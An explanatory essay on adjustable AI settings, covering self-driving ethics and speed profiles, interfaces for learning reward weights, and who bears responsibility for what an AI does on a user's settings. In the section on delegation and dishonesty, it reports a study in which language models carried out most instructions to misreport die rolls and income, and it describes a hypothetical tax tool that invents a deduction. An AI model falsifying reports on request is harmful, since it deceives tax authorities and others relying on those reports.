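Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that people would be safer if nobody could choose the ethics settings of autonomous vehicles. According to Bracanović's summary in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, they see the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if they had all cooperated.

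Take two drivers, with each one's risk of dying measured in some convenient unit, such as deaths per million years of driving.

| | Second driver considerate | Second driver selfish |
|---|---|---|
| First driver considerate | 2 each | First 4, second 1 |
| First driver selfish | First 1, second 4 | 3 each |

Each driver can lower their own risk by choosing the selfish setting, from 2 to 1 if the other driver is considerate and from 4 to 3 if the other is selfish. So both choose it and face a risk of 3, although each would face only 2 if both were considerate. Neither can fix this alone, because a driver who switches back to considerate goes from 3 to 4.

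Gogoll and Müller also give an example with three people in two cars. One car holds one person and the other holds two, and an accident will kill everyone in one of them. If each car is equally likely to control the outcome and protects its own occupants, an average of 1.5 people die. If both cars minimize deaths, one person dies. Someone who doesn't know which seat they will be in therefore has a one-in-two chance of dying if the cars protect their own occupants, and a one-in-three chance if they minimize deaths. Gogoll and Müller conclude that governments should require all cars to minimize harm to everyone affected.

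The argument depends on most people choosing the selfish setting. Contissa and colleagues cite surveys from 2015 that support this assumption. People approved of cars that minimize deaths but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers. In a poll that Bracanović cites, 64% of participants said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves.

But the table counts only each driver's own risk, and people may also care about the other driver's. With these numbers, anyone who cares more than half as much about the other driver's risk as about their own would choose the considerate setting, whatever the other driver did. In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, a survey in the UK and Japan, most Japanese respondents wanted cars to put pedestrians first. If they would choose that in their own cars, Japan might not have this dilemma, but it is easier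 to be generous when answering a survey than when choosing a real car's settings.

### Objections to a mandatory setting

The same survey provides a practical argument against a mandate. Whichever setting was required, fewer respondents would consider buying a driverless car than when no setting was specified. If driverless cars are much safer than human drivers, a rule that discourages people from buying them could cause more deaths than it prevents.

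Suppose human drivers cause 10 deaths over a certain distance, driverless cars with personal settings cause 5, and driverless cars with the mandatory setting cause 4. If driverless cars cover 80% of the distance when people can choose their settings, there are 6 deaths. If the mandate reduces their share to 60%, there are 6.4. With these invented figures, the mandate saves lives only if driverless cars still cover more than two thirds of the distance. A survey can't show what the real threshold is, because respondents were talking about hypothetical cars, and people may care less about a rule for very rare crashes once they are looking at prices.

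A government would also have to choose the rule, and minimizing expected deaths is only one candidate. Contissa and colleagues discuss a proposal by Derek Leben, based on John Rawls's theory of justice, to protect whoever would be worst off. Suppose going straight has a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian, and swerving has a 60% chance of killing each of three bystanders. A car that minimizes expected deaths would go straight, because that leads to 0.9 expected deaths rather than 1.8. Under Leben's rule it would swerve, because nobody would then face more than a 60% risk. Contissa and colleagues find this hard to accept, since someone equally likely to be any of the four people would have a 45% chance of dying if the car swerved and a 22.5% chance if it went straight.

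Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings and wants cars to have no rule for choosing one life over another. A selfish setting, he argues, uses strangers merely as a means of survival, without their consent. A mandatory setting does the same to anyone it sacrifices and also takes a serious moral decision away from individuals. Even someone who cares only about consequences should worry about side effects, such as the fear people might feel if they knew that any passing car could sacrifice them.

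This avoids having the state or the owner rank people's lives, but the car still has to do something when it can't stop in time. Always braking in a straight line is also a policy, and engineers can predict roughly whom the car will hit. It may be a good one, because it is simple and doesn't single anyone out, but it may also let more people die than necessary.

German law forbids a self-driving car's software from taking personal characteristics into account when the car can't avoid risking someone's life. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* notes that the law doesn't define these characteristics, so it is unclear whether a car may treat a jaywalker differently from someone obeying the law. It is also unclear whether the car may consider how many people it would hit.

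### Driving styles that people can already choose

Drivers can already choose settings that affect other people on the road. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise, offers five "speed profiles" from Sloth to Mad Max. According to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*, Tesla describes Mad Max as having "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the Hurry profile.

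In October 2025, the US road safety regulator asked Tesla for more information about its Mad Max mode after drivers reported on social media that it could exceed speed limits. Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) also reports that the regulator had already opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with the driver assistance system, based on 58 reports of traffic violations that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Those reports concern the system in general, so they don't show that Mad Max is more dangerous than the other profiles.

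The profiles replaced a simpler dial that let owners set a maximum speed, which Tesla removed in 2025. In August 2026, its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, indicated that the dial wouldn't come back, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026). A profile now controls both speed and style, and its behavior can change considerably between software updates. Some owners complain that Standard drives too fast, while others have found Mad Max driving below the speed limit. Many want to choose speed and style separately, and some often take over because the system is driving at the wrong speed.

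A cautious driver can therefore no longer set a maximum speed. The European version seems to have a maximum speed setting instead of the profiles, according to people who rode in test cars, cited in InsideEVs' *Tesla’s FSD Is Finally Approved In Europe. Only Not Everywhere Yet*.

This is a much more ordinary problem than the ethical knob, but it probably matters more, because cars choose a speed on every trip and almost never choose whom to kill. The incentives are similar, since the person who picks the fast profile arrives earlier but shares the added risk with cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers. People can already speed in an ordinary car, but a profile makes speeding a standing instruction rather than a choice made on a particular road.

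IT之家 also reports that Tesla now aims to train the system to match the preferences of the people in the car. If it learned those preferences from how people drive, it would have the same problem as engagement ranking, because someone who speeds when they are late may not want a car that always speeds.

### Which dials need limits

A company can leave a dial unrestricted when nearly all of the harm it might do falls on its user, who will notice the harm and can easily change the setting back. The case for a limit gets stronger as more of the harm falls on other people, or on the user at a later point when they can't undo it. A dial shouldn't exist if its purpose is to shift a serious risk onto people who haven't agreed to it. The table applies this test to some of the dials discussed so far.

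| Dial | Who may bear the cost | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Newer or older films, longer or shorter answers | The user, who can change it back | Leave free |
| Filter for gambling videos | The user, in a weak moment | Let users switch it on at once, but make them wait a day to switch it off |
| Less of a political or social value in a feed | The user, and perhaps public debate if many people do the same | Leave free, but break ties in favor of less hostile posts |
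| More agreement from a chatbot | The user and people the user deals with | Let it change the tone but not the facts or the advice |
| Driving speed | Everyone on the road | Let users go slower, but cap it at the legal limit |
| Weight on the passenger's life | People outside the car | Allow impartial and altruistic settings only |
| Weight on lives by age, sex or ethnicity | People with the wrong characteristics | Don't build it |

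The gambling filter is a case where a limit can give users more control. The delay prevents a person from cancelling a considered decision on impulse, but lets them cancel it if they still want to the next day.

Removing the selfish half of the ethical knob would end the prisoner's dilemma, because nobody could gain by switching to a selfish setting. People could still choose to take on more risk themselves to protect others, as many Japanese respondents apparently would. But a car may carry passengers who didn't choose the setting, so a parent who selects the altruistic setting for themselves shouldn't be able to select it for a child in the back seat.

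## Which ways of asking work better than a row of sliders?

Letting people set the sliders for one situation at a time is the improvement with the best evidence. In experiments with 90 people recruited online, this took about half as long as finding one setting that worked for all situations, and the AI behaved better. People can also compare results or describe what they want in words. These methods look promising, but few experiments have tested them directly against sliders with ordinary users.

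### Choosing between two examples

People can pick the better of two results, and software can work out weights that would explain their choices. As with ranking goals by priority, people don't have to set the weights themselves.

Take posts P and Q from the earlier example. P scores 0.8 for relevance and 0.5 for calmness, and Q scores 0.2 and 0.6. If the software starts with a weight of 1 on each quality, P has 1.3 points and Q has 0.8. The usual formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, turns this gap into a prediction:

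chance of choosing Q = 1 / (1 + e^(P's points − Q's points)) = 1 / (1 + e^0.5) = 38%

Suppose the user chooses Q. The software changes each weight according to how surprising the choice was and how much the posts differ in that quality:

change in weight = (1 − predicted chance of the choice) × (chosen post's score − other post's score)

| Quality | Old weight | Change | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
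| Relevance | 1.00 | 0.62 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.37 | 0.63 |
| Calmness | 1.00 | 0.62 × (0.6 − 0.5) = +0.06 | 1.06 |

Calmness now has 63% of the total weight instead of 50%. P is still ahead, by 1.03 to 0.76, because one answer changes the weights only a little. Real systems usually change them even less. The software can also only adjust the weights of qualities it measures, so if the user chose Q because a friend wrote it, the weight on relevance would still fall.

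The number of questions depends on how much the software has to learn. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites more than 700 comparisons for learning the whole reward when teaching a simulated robot to walk forward. Learning only a handful of weights takes far fewer.

Asking how much better one result is can reduce the number further. If we take the choice of Q at face value, we learn only that calmness has more than 86% of the weight. Suppose the user instead answers on a slider whose far end means Q is better by at least 0.1 points. An answer halfway to that end means Q is better by 0.05 points, which is true only if calmness has about 93% of the weight.

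People's slider answers are imprecise. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) assumed a typical error of 0.35 on a slider running from −1 to 1, based on pilot tests. Some people also push the slider all the way for a mild preference, so the software has to learn each person's habits as well as their preferences.

In one experiment 18 people, and in another 14, watched videos of a robot serving a drink. The videos differed in the drink, the robot's speed, its route around a pan and other details. After ten questions, software that had learned from slider answers predicted people's later answers better than software that had learned from choices. But the later answers also came from sliders, which may have given the slider-trained software an advantage. People found choosing easier, and they didn't rate the robot's final behavior significantly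 higher with either method.

One reason may be that slightly different weights often lead to the same best route. In a driving simulation by Wilde and colleagues, slider answers raised the match between the learned and true weights from 0.77 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect. The resulting behavior improved only from 97% to 100% of the best possible reward, so there was little improvement for anyone to notice.

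A person can also point to one result and ask for more or less of something, for example "like P, but calmer". This rules out posts with a calmness of 0.5 or less. That request doesn't show how much relevance the person would give up, so setting a weight takes more questions. If a language model has to write the calmer version, it may change other qualities too, as it does with other style requests.

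### Checking weights against past choices

People who want to set the numbers themselves can still use comparisons to check them. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well a set of weights agrees with choices that somebody has already made. If A is the number of pairs on which the weights and the person agree, and D is the number on which they disagree, then

coefficient = (A − D) / √((A + D + X) × (A + D + Y))

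X is the number of pairs that tie only under the weights, and Y is the number that tie only in the person's judgment. If 12 of 15 pairs agree, 3 disagree and none tie, the coefficient is (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6. The coefficient ranges from −1 for full disagreement to 1 for full agreement.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested the coefficient with 11 people who use reinforcement learning professionally or in research. The participants tuned eight reward weights for a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had chosen the better clip in each of 148 pairs, and participants watched 15 of those pairs to learn what that researcher wanted. Everyone could see the total reward that their weights gave each clip. Six of them also saw the coefficient, which updated whenever they changed a weight.

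The researchers then trained landers with each person's final weights. Landers touched down on the pad 63% of the time if their designer had seen the coefficient, and 20% of the time if not. People who saw it also reported a 30% lower workload.

These results depend on very few people. The average and standard error for the group without the coefficient imply that one person's landers almost always succeeded and the other four's almost never did. If a second person had done as well, the group's average would have roughly doubled. Participants were also matching someone else's preferences, so the experiment can't show whether the coefficient helps people work out their own.

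People still changed the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient, compared with 50 times without it. Software that learned the weights from the 148 choices did about as well, with 70% of landings on the pad. Once someone has made the comparisons, there may be little reason to tune the weights by hand, except to understand or correct them.

### Seeing the possible results first

Swing weighting asks people to think about the available range before they choose a weight. Software can also show them what different weights would produce. In *Interactive Reward Tuning* (2024), Shi, Zhu and colleagues built a map of a simulated robot's behaviors. Each dot is the behavior produced by one set of weights, and similar behaviors appear close together. When users select a group of dots, they see sample videos and the weights that produced them.

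In one example, a user wants a two-legged robot to do the splits. The reward combines the angle between the thighs, closeness to the ground, straight legs and a straight torso. One large group of dots has high weights on straight legs and a straight torso, and the videos show the robot keeping its body straight and falling over. The user moves to another group, filters out the falls and ends up with weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Before settling on these weights, the user can see that too much weight on straightness ruins the splits.

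Shi and colleagues tested the map only on simulated users, who had to find a target among 200 random dots. After about 15 questions, these users came closer to the target with the map than with pairwise choices. They scored 0.95 against 0.93 in one version and 0.97 against 0.90 in another, where 1 means finding the target exactly. But each time they used the map, they had to judge which of two groups was better on average. A real person might have to watch several videos to do that, so 15 map questions could take much longer than 15 pairwise choices. Shi and colleagues also assumed that the map placed similar behaviors together correctly.

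Kompatscher and colleagues later tried a related design with ten people who use reinforcement learning in their work. The participants taught a one-legged robot to hop to the right. They spent 21 minutes comparing ordinary pairs of videos and 21 minutes using a map on which they could compare whole groups.

| Result | Pairs | Map and groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences collected | – | 86.7% more |
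| Preferences that contradicted the stated aim | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |
| Ease of use | Rated higher | Rated lower |

Comparing two groups produces many preferences at once, so people didn't make 86.7% more decisions. Reward rose by about 60%, but with ten people the gain was not statistically significant. FCAI's *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training* gives the 60% figure in its summary and mentions the limited number of test subjects further down.

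A map like this needs a model that can already act on many different weights and a user who can read the map. A feed could apply the same idea more simply by showing the top five posts under three or four settings, side by side, and letting the user pick one. That would suit someone who doesn't know what "calmness at 75%" means but can recognize a feed they would like to read.

### Treating a setting as a clue

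Previews cover only the situations the software can show in advance. For the rest, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot treat the reward it receives as evidence of what the designer wants, not as the definition. The designer chose that reward with particular situations in mind, so it is weak evidence of what they want in others.

Suppose someone tests a robot in a garden with grass and dirt paths, and sets its reward so that it reaches a target quickly and stays off the grass. Later, the robot comes across lava. The reward doesn't mention lava because there was none in the garden. The software works backward from the setting with this rule:

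chance of choosing a setting ∝ e^(β × true value of the behavior it produced in the tests)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and β is how good the software assumes the person is at choosing settings. If β is 0, the setting is no evidence. The same setting would have worked equally well in the garden whatever the designer thinks of lava, so the tests don't change how likely each possible value for lava is.

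In an example with invented numbers, each step subtracts 1 point. The short route takes five steps, two of them across lava, and the detour takes nine.

| What crossing a lava square might be worth | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −3 | −9 |
| 0 | −5 | −9 |
| −5 | −15 | −9 |

A robot that takes the reward literally counts lava as 0 and crosses it. If the three values are equally likely, the short route is also better on average, at −7.7. A cautious robot compares the worst cases, −15 for the short route and −9 for the detour, and takes the detour. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists other ways to be cautious, such as comparing each state's reward with that of a familiar baseline.

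This could matter a good deal for personal assistants. Someone who turns up "speed" after testing an assistant on routine emails hasn't said how quickly it should transfer money. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that a robot unsure of its reward could also ask for help. Asking seems better here than guessing.

A robot that always plans for the worst might be too cautious to cross a new carpet. The method also assumes that the setting worked reasonably well in the situations the person had in mind. The trained people who wrote rewards for Hungry Thirsty showed that this isn't always true.

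### One situation at a time

The same reasoning lets software combine several settings into one. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, asked people to set sliders for a robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. When a setting that works in one room fails in the next, changing it to suit the second may spoil it for the first. So people set the sliders separately for each room, and the software looked for a single set of weights under which all the resulting movements would have been good.

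Sixty people tried this with the robot arm and another thirty with a simple navigation game. They also did each task the usual way, by looking for a single setting that worked everywhere. Choosing separate settings took 51.4% less time on average, and people found it much easier. In new situations, the combined weights also produced behavior whose shortfall from the best possible reward was 69.8% smaller.

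Separate settings still did better when the researchers applied the same inference to the single settings, so the benefit doesn't come only from the inference. In further tests with the navigation game, the method had the clearest advantage when each situation involved three or four of the five qualities. With three, seven or nine situations instead of five, it no longer saved a significant amount of time.

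People saw the movement they were supposed to produce, so they didn't have to decide what they wanted. The method also assumes that one set of weights explains all the settings. If someone wants serious news in the morning and jokes at night, averaging the two would give them a worse feed at both times. Feed software would have to determine whether two settings reflect one preference or two.

### Asking in words

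One Bluesky user wanted to see research posts from the people they followed but not their political posts. *Bonsai* (2025), by El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, describes a program that can follow such requests. The user writes what they want, and a language model turns it into a list of sources and instructions that the user can edit. The user sets each instruction's strength, from "strongly preferred" to "never". The model then scores every post from 0 to 10, and the user chooses how much relevance, recency and popularity count in the ranking.

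Fifteen people, all but one of them academics, used Bonsai for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. They asked for things that would each need a separate slider or filter, such as links to computer code, posts in Spanish, or no "outrage-farming". One person who had used other feed builders said that a feed that took five minutes in Bonsai would probably have taken hours with those.

Words were less useful for wishes that people couldn't define or were uncomfortable stating. One participant struggled to describe their own sense of humor. Another wanted less news about a war but felt it was wrong to write that down. El Malki and colleagues also found that people sometimes asked for things the program couldn't do, such as finding users who lived nearby. The program tried anyway, so users had to discover the problem from their feeds.

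Language also loses some precision. "Shown less often" always means a score of 1 or 2 out of 10, so users can't ask for exactly half as many posts on a topic. The designers also fixed the weights for popularity, which counts a reply as two likes and a repost as three, whatever the user writes.

The instructions stay visible, and participants could usually connect a post to something they had asked for, but they often couldn't tell which source the post came from or which edit would improve the feed. A written instruction is easier to read than a weight of 0.4, but checking how the language model interpreted it is harder than checking a multiplication. Other people compared a sample of posts with the written instructions and judged 70% relevant, 16% irrelevant and 7% to be posts the instructions should have excluded.

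Four participants put in a lot of work and thought it was worth it. Five were satisfied after small edits. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either gave up on it or built a different one. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many would have done better with sliders.

*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways to build a filter for unwanted YouTube comments, none of which used sliders. In the study, 37 people without programming skills had 15 minutes with each method. Writing instructions generally worked better than labeling examples or writing keyword rules. The filters built from instructions caught more of the unwanted comments, and the share of hidden comments that were unwanted was similar to that of the other methods.

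People still had reasons to prefer the other methods. Labeling was easiest when they could recognize an unwanted comment but not define it, and rules were easiest for a specific topic or event. Written instructions were also hard to refine, and the filters often stopped improving within five minutes. Some people then added comments the filter had misjudged to their instructions as examples, or wrote instructions that looked like rules.

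### A conversation about what a word means

A person may write "be respectful" without having decided what that means. In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2024) tested a chatbot that helps people decide. It shows a few examples of an agent's behavior, and the person explains whether each is acceptable. The chatbot then infers which features the person is likely judging by and suggests others to consider. Finally, it asks about a case where it can't confidently predict the person's answer.

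In one experiment, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples among its neighbors' orchards was respectful. Between them, they used 12 criteria, such as whether the agent stayed on its own land or picked up other people's garbage, and only two people used the same set. A single "respect" slider would have hidden these differences.

The table shows how often each method predicted a person's judgment of new cases. The orchard figures weight respectful and disrespectful cases equally, so guessing would score 50%.

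| Method | Orchard | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 68% | 65% |
| First explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network trained on 30 of the person's own judgments | 59% | 79% |
| Neural network trained on everyone's judgments | 48% | 77% |

The conversation worked best for respect, where people disagreed most. For the car dilemmas, plain judgments were more accurate and faster. People took about 12 minutes to judge 50 dilemmas, so 30 would have taken about seven minutes. The conversation took more than 18. The network had an advantage, though, because it received a ready-made list of who was at risk in each dilemma. When it had to work from pictures, its accuracy with one person's judgments fell to 67%.

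The full conversation may also be less accurate than it looks. People judged the test cases after talking to the chatbot, and several said its suggestions had changed their idea of respect. Some of the accuracy could therefore come from the chatbot influencing people's answers as well as learning from them. Blair and colleagues didn't train an agent with any of these rewards, so we don't yet know whether one would behave as people wanted.

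### Which methods to combine

| Method | What the person does | What the software works out | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choices | Picks the better result | Weights that explain the choices | Easier than slider answers, but each answer gives less information |
| Slider answers | Says how much better one result is | The same weights from fewer questions | Better predictions, with no clear gain in behavior |
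| Agreement coefficient | Sets weights and sees a score | How well they fit earlier choices | Better results for a few specialists |
| Map of results | Explores and compares groups | A reward that fits the preferred groups | More feedback from ten specialists, with an uncertain gain in behavior |
| One situation at a time | Sets sliders separately for each | Weights that fit all the situations | Faster and better for 90 people, who saw the target |
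| Setting as a clue | Sets a reward once | What else the person might have meant | Little for the cautious version, which researchers tested in small simulated worlds |
| Written request | Describes what they want | Rules and a score for each item | Better comment filters than labels or keyword rules, but hard to refine |
| Conversation | Explains examples and considers suggestions | How the person would judge new cases | Good where people disagree, worse than plain judgments elsewhere |

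These methods have different weaknesses, so combining them makes sense. A user could first write a request, which the software turns into a few visible weights and filters. The software could then show posts from before and after the change, and ask the user to choose between two posts whenever their preference is unclear. If the user's choices raise the weight on calmness from 50% to 63%, the software should show the change and let them undo it.

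An experiment by Muslimani and colleagues illustrates why learned weights should stay visible. They taught cars in a racing game to drive aggressively, using comparisons that treated collisions as one sign of aggression. The software raised the weight on overtaking from the usual 0.5 to 2.7 and cut the penalty for collisions from 0.5 to almost nothing. The cars crashed more often than with the standard reward and didn't finish significantly higher. The software had followed the comparisons correctly, but someone who wanted bold overtaking without the crashes could see the low collision penalty in the weights and raise it.

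The chatbot experiment with sample answers suggested that people can't always tell from a number whether a weight is right, so visible weights aren't enough without a preview. Several Bonsai users wanted to correct the feed while reading it, and one suggested that the user and the recommendation algorithm share the work.

No published study seems to have tested this whole combination. Researchers also don't appear to have compared value sliders, pairwise choices and written requests on the same people's feeds, or checked whether ordinary users notice mistakes in the weights software has learned for them. A good experiment would let people use each method for a few weeks, then ask them to pick the feed they wanted without telling them which method produced each one.

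## Who is responsible for what an AI does on a user's settings?

It is fair to hold users responsible for what an AI does on their settings if they could foresee the effect, could change the setting, and had an acceptable alternative. Many controls fail at least one of these conditions. Even when a control meets all three, the company remains responsible for how it built it. Offering a control also doesn't cancel a company's other legal duties in the European Union or the United Kingdom.

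### Cause, blame and liability

Suppose a freelance designer uses AI software to file a tax return. The software has a slider that runs from "accurate" to "biggest refund", and the designer moves it three quarters of the way toward "biggest refund". The software claims a deduction for a home office that doesn't exist, which cuts the tax bill by $900. A year later, the tax office demands the $900 and adds a penalty of $180.

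The designer helped cause the false claim, which wouldn't have appeared with the slider at "accurate". But it also wouldn't have appeared if the company had blocked claims that lack evidence. Most bad outcomes have several causes, so identifying them does little to settle who is responsible.

Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, and legal responsibility concerns who has to pay or change what they do. Someone can have one without the other. Taxpayers generally have to answer for their returns even if someone else prepared them, so the tax office can pursue a designer who did nothing blameworthy. A company can also deserve blame for a product that breaks no law.

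Users deserve blame for the result of a setting to the extent that they meet three conditions.

1. They could have foreseen the effect with reasonable effort. Reading a one-line warning is reasonable effort, but trying out forty slider positions isn't.
2. They could change the setting, and the change would last. If the software switches back by itself, the result no longer comes from the user's choice.
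3. They had an acceptable alternative. Someone who can avoid a setting only by giving up a service they depend on hasn't really agreed to what it does.

One party's blame doesn't have to reduce another's. If the designer knew the claim was false and the company knew its software invented claims, both may be fully to blame. Proving that a user was careless therefore doesn't clear the company.

### A vague dial makes it easier to cheat

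The tax slider resembles one that researchers have tested. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) showed 597 Americans ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

The researchers randomly divided people into four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the others instructed a simple program to do it.

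| How people gave instructions | What they had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No program | Report each roll themselves | 95% |
| Rules | Choose the number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Examples | Pick one of three sets of sample reports to train the program | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a seven-position dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

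In a second experiment with 801 people, those in the last three groups could choose whether to use the program. About half did, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first experiment.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. To cheat with rules, a person has to tell the program to report a six when the die shows a one. With the dial, they can ask for profit and let the program misreport the roll. The researchers cite a similar case outside the laboratory, in which ride-sharing software told to maximize profit prompted drivers to relocate to create artificial price surges.

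This explanation doesn't account for why honesty fell with rules, which are as explicit as lying in person. The researchers hadn't expected that result. Just having a program in between may have made cheating feel less serious.

Only 15% of the people who used the dial counted as honest, but the other 85% may not all have set out to cheat. Only the end position of the dial counted as honest, so a person who picked one of the seven positions at random would have had a 14% chance of counting as honest. Someone who chose the position next to "maximize accuracy" may not have realized that any step away from it meant false reports. Still, the main results held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories, and when they changed the labels on the dial, so the dial very probably did increase cheating.

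Vague instructions don't always have this effect. When 390 other people wrote instructions in their own words, as vaguely as they liked, about 25% said they had asked for at least some cheating, roughly the same share as with rules. The dial may have encouraged cheating because it put honesty and money at opposite ends of one scale, which made some dishonesty look like a normal compromise.

The program also never refused. In the written version and in a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, human assistants carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 60% to 95%. The much newer models that have replaced them may behave differently. Adding an explicit ban on false reports to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating more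 than general reminders about honesty did.

These experiments don't show that people who use a vague dial deserve less blame, since people can feel less responsible without being so. The task was simple, and most of those who chose "maximize profit" could probably foresee false reports. The stakes were also small, at most 25 extra cents, so people might behave differently when a lie could ruin someone.

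A vague dial makes blame harder to assign, because others can't tell from the setting alone whether a user honestly failed to foresee what the software would do or is only pretending. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance. The tax company could do this by showing the user each claim and asking them to confirm it.

### Control can lower people's guard

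A control can also make its user less careful about risks it doesn't cover. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein call this the "control paradox" and test it in three experiments with students.

In the first, 132 students answered up to 40 questions for their profiles on a new campus website. The researchers told one group that the site would publish every profile, and the other that it would publish a random half. The second group ran less risk, yet they answered only 61.5% of the most personal questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group. Brandimarte and colleagues think leaving publication to chance made people feel less in control.

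The second experiment, with 200 students, varied who could see the profiles. When publication was left to chance, people answered fewer personal questions if both students and teachers could read the answers. When publication was certain, adding teachers to the audience made less difference. Feeling in control of publication seems to have distracted people from who would read their answers.

The third experiment gave people more control instead of less. The researchers asked 134 students about things like stealing and drug use. They told some students that answering a question gave permission to publish the answer. Others could tick a box to allow publication, either once for all their answers or separately for each one. All of them could keep an answer private by leaving the question blank. Still, the share of answers that people released was about 25 percentage points higher with one box,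 and 36 points higher with a box for each question, than with no box. Another group was also asked to release their gender, age and country of birth, which make a person much easier to identify, and all of them agreed.

The first experiment is the hardest to interpret, because choosing which profiles to publish by lottery might have seemed odd or careless to the students. Brandimarte and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no objective standard for how much the students should have revealed.

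There is mixed support for part of their explanation, that control makes people less worried and that less worried people reveal more. Masur and Ranzini repeated three other well-known studies of online privacy. They expected worried people to disclose less, as earlier research had found, but in their data worried people disclosed more. This doesn't refute the control paradox, because they didn't repeat the experiments behind it.

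None of these students set a dial on an AI, but the same thing could happen with one. A parent who turns a "mature content" slider to its lowest position may stop checking what a child watches. If the filter then misses something, the company can't fairly say the parent should have kept checking, because its own slider made that seem unnecessary. Brandimarte and colleagues note that companies use privacy controls to deflect criticism, and that Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, promoted them as a way to share with "more confidence".

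### The work of managing your own settings

Even people who want controls find them laborious. In *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media*, Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 24 social media users for about 80 minutes each while they tried controls for hiding offensive comments in a simulated feed. The controls were a word filter, an on-off switch for "toxic" comments, and two sliders, one that hid the most toxic comments first and another that hid a growing share of all toxic comments. The researchers also showed them Bleep, an Intel tool for filtering voice chat in games, with separate sliders for categories such as misogyny and name-calling.

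Many people were enthusiastic, especially about separate categories, but they had trouble predicting what the sliders would do. Several found "toxicity" too vague. One couldn't see why the slider treated one insult as worse than another. Another asked what would happen if she allowed name-calling but blocked misogyny, since a single comment can contain both.

Some participants resented the work. One woman, who used social media to relax during lunch breaks, objected that she would be "designing or customizing or engineering" for free. Others were willing to spend time on settings because a rule made for everyone would not suit them. The researchers had recruited people likely to benefit from such tools, so the general public may be less patient.

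Most interviewees wanted platforms and users to share responsibility. They thought platforms should remove the worst content for everybody, partly because children and people with few technical skills may be unable to set up filters. They also agreed that useful public information, such as news of missing children, should reach everyone regardless of their settings.

One woman who had received rape threats didn't want to hide them, because they could warn her of an attack. A filter would have hidden the threats without stopping the person sending them, so it wasn't an acceptable alternative to action by the platform.

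The legal scholar Daniel Solove made a broader version of this argument about privacy in 2013. Under what he calls privacy self-management, the law often gives people information and a right to consent, then leaves them to weigh the harms and benefits themselves. He argues that this fails even for careful people because too many organizations hold their data, and because facts that seemed harmless when people agreed to share each one can cause harm when combined. Samson reports a similar view from Acquisti and colleagues, who hold that "empowering" consumers isn't enough because they can't always work out what is in their interest.

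Both problems apply to dials. A user with five apps and twenty settings in each has a hundred to manage, and the effect of one setting may depend on the others.

But Solove also warned that a government that overrides people's choices to protect them takes away choices that some of them made sensibly. The work of managing settings can also be reduced. Good defaults protect people who never open the settings, and a single lasting choice takes little effort. One of the people Jhaver and colleagues interviewed found the controls demanding but expected to change them rarely once they were set up. Self-management is therefore more reasonable for a few settings that stay in place than for dozens that need constant attention.

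### When the nearest person takes the blame

After an accident, people often blame whoever was closest to the controls. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology instead, because the blame falls on someone who had only limited control over it.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off backup pumps because they thought the system had too much water. No instrument directly showed the cooling water level, and the managers had not fixed a recurring problem with clogged filters. Journalists nevertheless blamed human error in early headlines.

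American news reports also focused on the pilots after Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and the crew had misread the situation. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on that plane.

A person who has moved a slider could easily end up in the same position. The company has a record of the setting, but outsiders can't see how the company chose the slider's range or trained the model. Users may even accept the blame, as people did in the placebo experiments when random controls gave them surprising posts.

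However, the comparison has limits. The pilots had a few minutes to deal with an emergency, while most users can take their time setting a dial. Some users also know exactly what they are asking for, as many who chose "maximize profit" presumably did, so calling all users victims of the technology would excuse too much.

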